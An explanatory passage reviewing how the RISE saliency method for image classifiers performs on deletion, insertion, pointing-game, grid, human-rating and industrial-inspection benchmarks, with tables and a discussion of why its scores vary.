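In 2018 RISE came first on both measures with both networks, ahead even of Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals. Its narrowest lead, over LIME in deletion on VGG16, was 0.0034, and RISE's own standard deviation over three runs was 0.0025. LIME also used only 1,000 masked copies of each image, while RISE used 4,000 or 8,000.

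RISE was the only black-box method in the pointing game. Petsiuk and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier paper. The two strongest of those methods were CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, and c-MWP, a method from Zhang and colleagues that passes a signal backwards through the network.

| Network and dataset | CAM | c-MWP | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, VOC | cannot run | 80.0% | 87.3% |
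| VGG16, COCO | cannot run | 49.6% | 50.7% |
| ResNet50, VOC | 90.6% | 89.2% | 88.9% |
| ResNet50, COCO | 58.4% | 57.4% | 55.6% |

RISE led on VGG16 and came a close third on ResNet50, a good result for a method with no access to the network's internals. However, newer search methods have since done much better on deletion and insertion.

Sakowicz's four scores are all 8 to 10% lower than the published ones, which is better for deletion and worse for insertion. As in the published results, ResNet50 scored higher than VGG16 on both measures. But his insertion score for ResNet50, 0.658, would put RISE last in the 2018 comparison instead of first. He did not rerun the other methods, whose scores might have dropped for the same reason, so his experiment neither confirms nor refutes RISE's lead.

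He ruled out his analysis code, the logic of the tests and his use of low-precision arithmetic, but never found the cause. Lower probabilities throughout would produce a similar drop in all four scores. This could happen if, for example, one study tracked the class in the dataset's label and the other tracked the class the network predicted, which always has the highest probability. Petsiuk and colleagues used the predicted class.

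Insertion scores in other papers differ even more. Novello and colleagues got 0.554 for RISE with ResNet50 on ImageNet, while their deletion score of 0.114 was close to the original. Insertion scores are therefore only comparable within the same experiment.

The deletion and insertion scores also depend on how confident the network is, because both are areas under a curve of raw probability. VGG16 has lower deletion scores than ResNet50 with every method in the table, and lower insertion scores, probably because it is less confident. ResNet50 is therefore better only on insertion, though Petsiuk and colleagues write that its values are better because it is the better classifier. Brunke and colleagues point out the same problem with individual images. If the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.4 and another 0.9, the second can fall much further, so it counts for more in the average.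 Dividing each curve by the probability for the whole image would correct this.

### Tests that hide pixels

Deletion replaces pixels with the same grey that fills RISE's masks, so the grey can distort both the map and its score. In Agarwal and Nguyen's freight car example, covering the background with grey removed nearly all of the class's probability, even though the car was in full view. RISE would give that background a high value, and the map would then get a good deletion score because greying out the background lowers the probability. Both results would come from the effect of the grey and wouldn't show how the network recognises a freight car in an ordinary photograph.

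Brunke and colleagues compared RISE with Grad-CAM on single images, removing one pixel at a time, to test how much the choice of fill for the removed pixels matters. With the mean colour as the fill, Grad-CAM did better on a photograph of a chimpanzee and RISE did better on one of a beacon. On a photograph of a flamingo, Grad-CAM did better with the mean colour, but RISE did better with a blurred copy of the image.

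They also removed the flamingo's pixels in the opposite order, least salient first, which produces the same series of images as insertion, but in reverse. Even with the same blurred fill, the order of removal changed which of the two maps won. RISE won when the most salient pixels were removed first and lost when the least salient were.

The flamingo example is also some evidence against the worry about resemblance. Brunke and colleagues made the RISE map with the mean colour, yet it scored better when the test used blur. RISE's lead on insertion in 2018 is further evidence against it, since that test starts from a blurred canvas that looks quite unlike a RISE mask. Resemblance probably accounts for some of RISE's success on deletion, but a few pictures aren't enough to tell how much.

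They also don't show how often changing the fill reverses the result. A lead averaged over 50,000 photographs is much stronger evidence than a lead on one, but it was still measured with a particular fill. Repeating the comparison with a second fill would show whether the lead holds more generally.

### Boxes drawn by people

The pointing game avoids the problem of how to fill in removed pixels because it only checks whether the most salient pixel is on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues object that it can penalise an accurate map of a network that relies on the background. They argue that a test without human judgement better reflects how the classifier uses the image.

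*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) similarly argues that a correct explanation of a real photograph is fundamentally ill-defined, because the model may rely on shortcuts that people would not expect.

Networks can use the background as evidence, which is a good reason not to judge a single map against a box drawn around the object. This reason is less convincing for averages over thousands of images. A network that recognises cows in fields, barns and trucks must be getting much of its evidence from the cows, so a method that usually misses them is probably poor. But a difference of two or three percentage points, like the one between RISE and CAM on ResNet50, could easily come from the network's use of the background.

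Large boxes are a more practical problem, because a point can easily land inside one by chance. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eight networks. A randomly chosen pixel landed inside the object's box 61% of the time. Eleven of the methods could run on ResNet-50. Eight of them scored at least 92%, while RISE and plain gradients tied for the lowest score, 82%.

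RISE ranked much lower here than it did in 2018, possibly in part because it used fewer masks. It took 0.67 seconds per map, compared with 8.4 seconds for 8,000 masks in Novello and colleagues' tests, though newer hardware could also explain some or all of that difference. Nishankar and colleagues' statistical test across all eight networks also found no significant difference between RISE and the best method.

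A stricter follow-up test replaced the boxes with exact outlines and measured how much of each map's total saliency fell inside them. Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing score on three networks, but only 51% to 60% of its saliency was on the object. The stricter test covered only gradient methods and the Grad-CAM family, so it doesn't show how RISE ranks.

### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid the argument about boxes by building a test case in which they know what the model uses. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a detector when they planted coloured dots to test D-RISE. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* uses filled and empty circles, squares and triangles pasted onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the class, so any saliency there is an error. This test was developed for methods related to Grad-CAM.

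*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and its follow-up, *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), test RISE and other methods on two-by-two grids of ImageNet photographs, making 2,000 maps per method in each of three settings. In the first, GridPG, each method maps each of the four photographs in turn. In the other two, DiFull and DiPart, the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to reveal whether a method highlights anything that looks like the class, even if the model did not use it.

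RISE should in principle do well with such duplicates, because a photograph that doesn't affect the score gets the same expected value as any other irrelevant region. A method that uses features inside the network doesn't guarantee this.

The way a test scores a map can still put RISE at a disadvantage. A natural measure for a grid of four photographs is the share of total saliency that falls on the correct one. If only that photograph affects the score, as only cell A does in the four-cell image, RISE's exact values are 0.9 for it and 0.5 for each of the others, so it gets only 37.5% of the total. Debiased RISE gives it 100%, although the two maps rank the photographs identically. Anyone who runs RISE in a test that adds up saliency should therefore debias the map first.

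The grids measure 448 by 448 pixels, four times the usual area. Both papers used fewer masks than Petsiuk and colleagues to save computing time. They report similar results from a subset of experiments run with 6,000 masks.

### Ratings from people

Qiu and colleagues asked 39 people to rate maps from RISE and from RISE+, their version that gives less weight to abnormal-looking masked images. RISE lost on all five questions:

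| Question | Effect size, *d* |
|---|---|
| Quality of the explanation | 2.37 |
| Trust | 2.29 |
| Understanding | 2.09 |
| Satisfaction | 1.81 |
| Curiosity | 1.25 |

The effect size here is the average difference between a person's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across people. If the differences follow a bell curve, a *d* of 2.37 means about 99 people in 100 would rate RISE+ higher, and a *d* of 1.25 means about 89 in 100. The effect size measures how consistently people preferred RISE+, but not how many points higher they rated it.

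People could judge only how sensible a map looked, so their judgments don't show that RISE+ is more accurate. A more useful study would ask people to predict, with and without the map, how the classifier responds to a changed image.

The Mechanical Turk study of D-RISE came closer to this, because its participants in effect chose between a stronger and a weaker detector. They picked the stronger one only moderately often.

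### Wafers and manufactured parts

Factories use image classifiers to find defects, and engineers often check these classifiers with heatmaps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* examines whether the choice of heatmap method should depend on the network. It pairs each of four networks with the method that best suits its structure. Three are paired with Grad-CAM, and ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, is paired with Attention Rollout, which multiplies all the layers' attention matrices to estimate how much each image patch contributes to the answer.

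RISE serves as the control for whether differences between networks come from the networks or from the explanation methods. If the differences shrink when RISE is used to explain every network, they come from the explanation methods. RISE used 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid with a keep probability of one half.

The main dataset, WM-811K, contains maps of semiconductor wafers, in which each pixel marks a working chip, a faulty chip or the empty background. The networks sort them into nine classes, such as a ring of faults around the edge. These are the results for 198 wafers, along with the deletion score for removing pixels in random order:

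| Network | Deletion, random | Deletion, paired method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, paired method | Insertion, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.531 | 0.858 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.501 | 0.823 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.475 | 0.432 | 0.096 | 0.480 | 0.823 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.689 | 0.818 |

On every network, RISE was far better than the method paired with it. With RISE, the large differences between networks almost disappeared, so they had come mostly from the explanation methods. Grad-CAM was a weak comparison, since its ranking of the pixels was about as good as a random one on the two convolutional networks (ResNet18 and DenseNet121).

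The wafers also suit RISE unusually well. Zero means empty background, so a masked wafer looks like a wafer with missing chips, which is a less odd input for the network than a photograph with grey patches. But RISE, deletion and insertion all use zero as the fill, so the resemblance between the method and the tests could help RISE most here. When the audit repeated the deletion test with blur, Attention Rollout's score went from 0.221 to 0.693, and it fell from first to third among the paired methods. The blur test did not include RISE, so RISE's lead on wafers has been shown only with the zero fill.

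The second dataset, MVTec AD, has photographs of 15 kinds of product and material, such as transistors and leather. The networks, which had already trained on ImageNet, learned to label each photograph as good or defective. The audit then explained 200 photographs of defective items, and RISE did much worse:

| Network | Deletion, paired method | Deletion, RISE | Insertion, paired method | Insertion, RISE |
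|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.846 | 0.905 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.909 | 0.927 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.944 | 0.937 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.855 | 0.792 |

On deletion, Grad-CAM beat RISE by a wide margin on three networks, and RISE was better only on ViT-Tiny. On insertion, RISE was slightly ahead on two networks and behind on the other two.

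The audit also measured how well the maps matched defects people had marked. It kept the most salient half of each map and divided its overlap with the defect by the total area the two covered. RISE scored higher than Grad-CAM on all three networks (0.206 against 0.141 on DenseNet121, for example) but lower than Attention Rollout on ViT-Tiny (0.116 against 0.244). Scores on this measure are low because half the picture is always kept. If a defect covers 5% of the picture, even a map that ranks the defect first can score only 0.10.

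### Why RISE did badly on MVTec AD

With RISE's ranking, DenseNet121's average score was about 0.94 both as pixels disappeared from the photograph and as they reappeared on an empty canvas. The network apparently classifies a product as defective when much of it is missing, which is reasonable, since a blank patch on leather looks like damage. This would explain the scores more simply than the audit's suggestion that pretrained networks may encode images in very different ways.

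If so, most RISE masks get a high score for "defective" whether or not they show the real defect. The map then has very little contrast, and noise determines much of its ranking. Grad-CAM avoids this problem because it makes its map without hiding anything. Its better deletion scores show that hiding the right region first can still lower the network's confidence. Checking how much the scores vary between masks would test this explanation without extra computation. Filling the gaps with the texture of an undamaged product might also help.

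The audit tested a different possibility, that the cells were too large for small defects. On a 256-pixel photograph, an 8 by 8 grid has cells 32 pixels wide. These are RISE's deletion scores with finer grids:

| Grid | Photographs | ResNet18 with attention | Swin-Tiny | DenseNet121 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 200 | 0.886 | 0.709 | 0.938 | 0.656 |
| 16 × 16 | 50 | 0.893 | 0.855 | 0.960 | 0.989 |
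| 32 × 32 | 50 | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.939 | 0.914 |

A finer grid did not systematically improve the scores, and ViT-Tiny's became far worse, going from 0.656 to 0.989. The scores can't be compared exactly because the sample sizes differed, but using 50 photographs instead of 200 is unlikely to explain so large a change.

The audit concludes that the coarse grid alone does not explain RISE's poor results, but it did not increase the number of masks along with the number of cells. Going from 64 cells to 1,024 can require 16 times as many masks if the program subtracts the mean score, and up to 256 times as many if it uses raw scores, as the audit did. The finer maps were probably very noisy, so small cells might still work with enough masks. The audit acknowledges that the number of masks, the keep probability and the fill are untested on this dataset, and it used only one training run of each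 network.

It advises using RISE as an offline check on faster methods and reporting the fill with every score. The results on wafers support this, but on MVTec AD, an engineer using RISE as the reference would have rejected Grad-CAM maps that did better on deletion.

### Images and networks that suit random masks

Sakowicz's reproduction shows how much the number of objects matters. He sorted the 50,000 photographs by the number of marked objects and computed RISE's scores for each group. These are the results with ResNet50:

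| Objects in the photograph | Photographs | Deletion | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,285 | 0.096 | 0.667 | 88.7% |
| 2 to 4 | 9,337 | 0.104 | 0.638 | 84.6% |
| 5 or more | 2,378 | 0.132 | 0.600 | 75.9% |

All three measures get worse as the number of objects grows. Part of this comes from the tests. With several goldfish in view, the probability stays high until most of them are removed, even if the map is perfect. The objects are also smaller. A single object's box covers 49% of the photograph on average, while each box in the last group covers 8%. Low contrast in the maps probably contributes too, because several copies of an object make RISE's masks uninformative at a keep probability of one half.

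The network matters as well. These are the pointing results of Nishankar and colleagues for RISE and two common alternatives:

| Network | RISE | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
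| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

RISE beat Grad-CAM only on the two EfficientViT networks. These use a form of attention that needs less computation and spreads information evenly across the image, so Grad-CAM's maps highlight the wrong places. RISE doesn't depend on where a network stores its features, which makes it a sensible choice when nobody knows whether the usual white-box methods work on a new design.

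On Swin-B and PVT-v2, RISE was only slightly better than picking a pixel at random. One possible reason is that these networks stay confident when half the picture is missing, so nearly every mask gets a high score. RISE did better on the smaller of the two EfficientViT networks, which fits this explanation because the smaller network probably loses confidence more easily. A lower keep probability, or subtracting the mean score, might improve RISE's results on strong networks.

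Nishankar and colleagues also altered each image slightly and measured how much the map changed in proportion to its size. RISE was the most consistent method by average rank, with changes of 0.19 to 0.44 across the eight networks. Grad-CAM's changes ranged from 0.18 to 1.94, and a variant, Grad-CAM++, reached 17.18 on ViT-B/16. However, the researchers fixed the random seed. If that gave the original and altered images the same masks, much of the sampling noise would have cancelled out, and two ordinary runs of RISE would differ by more.

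Two of their other measures are not very informative about RISE. One hides 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, and checks whether the score falls more when those pixels are more salient. The results were close to zero for every method, and a statistical test found no difference between the methods. The other, sparseness, is high when a few pixels hold most of the saliency. RISE scored only 0.02 to 0.04, compared with at least 0.76 for LIME. A score that low means all the pixels have nearly the same saliency, probably more because RISE adds a constant to every pixel than because it fails to single out the object.
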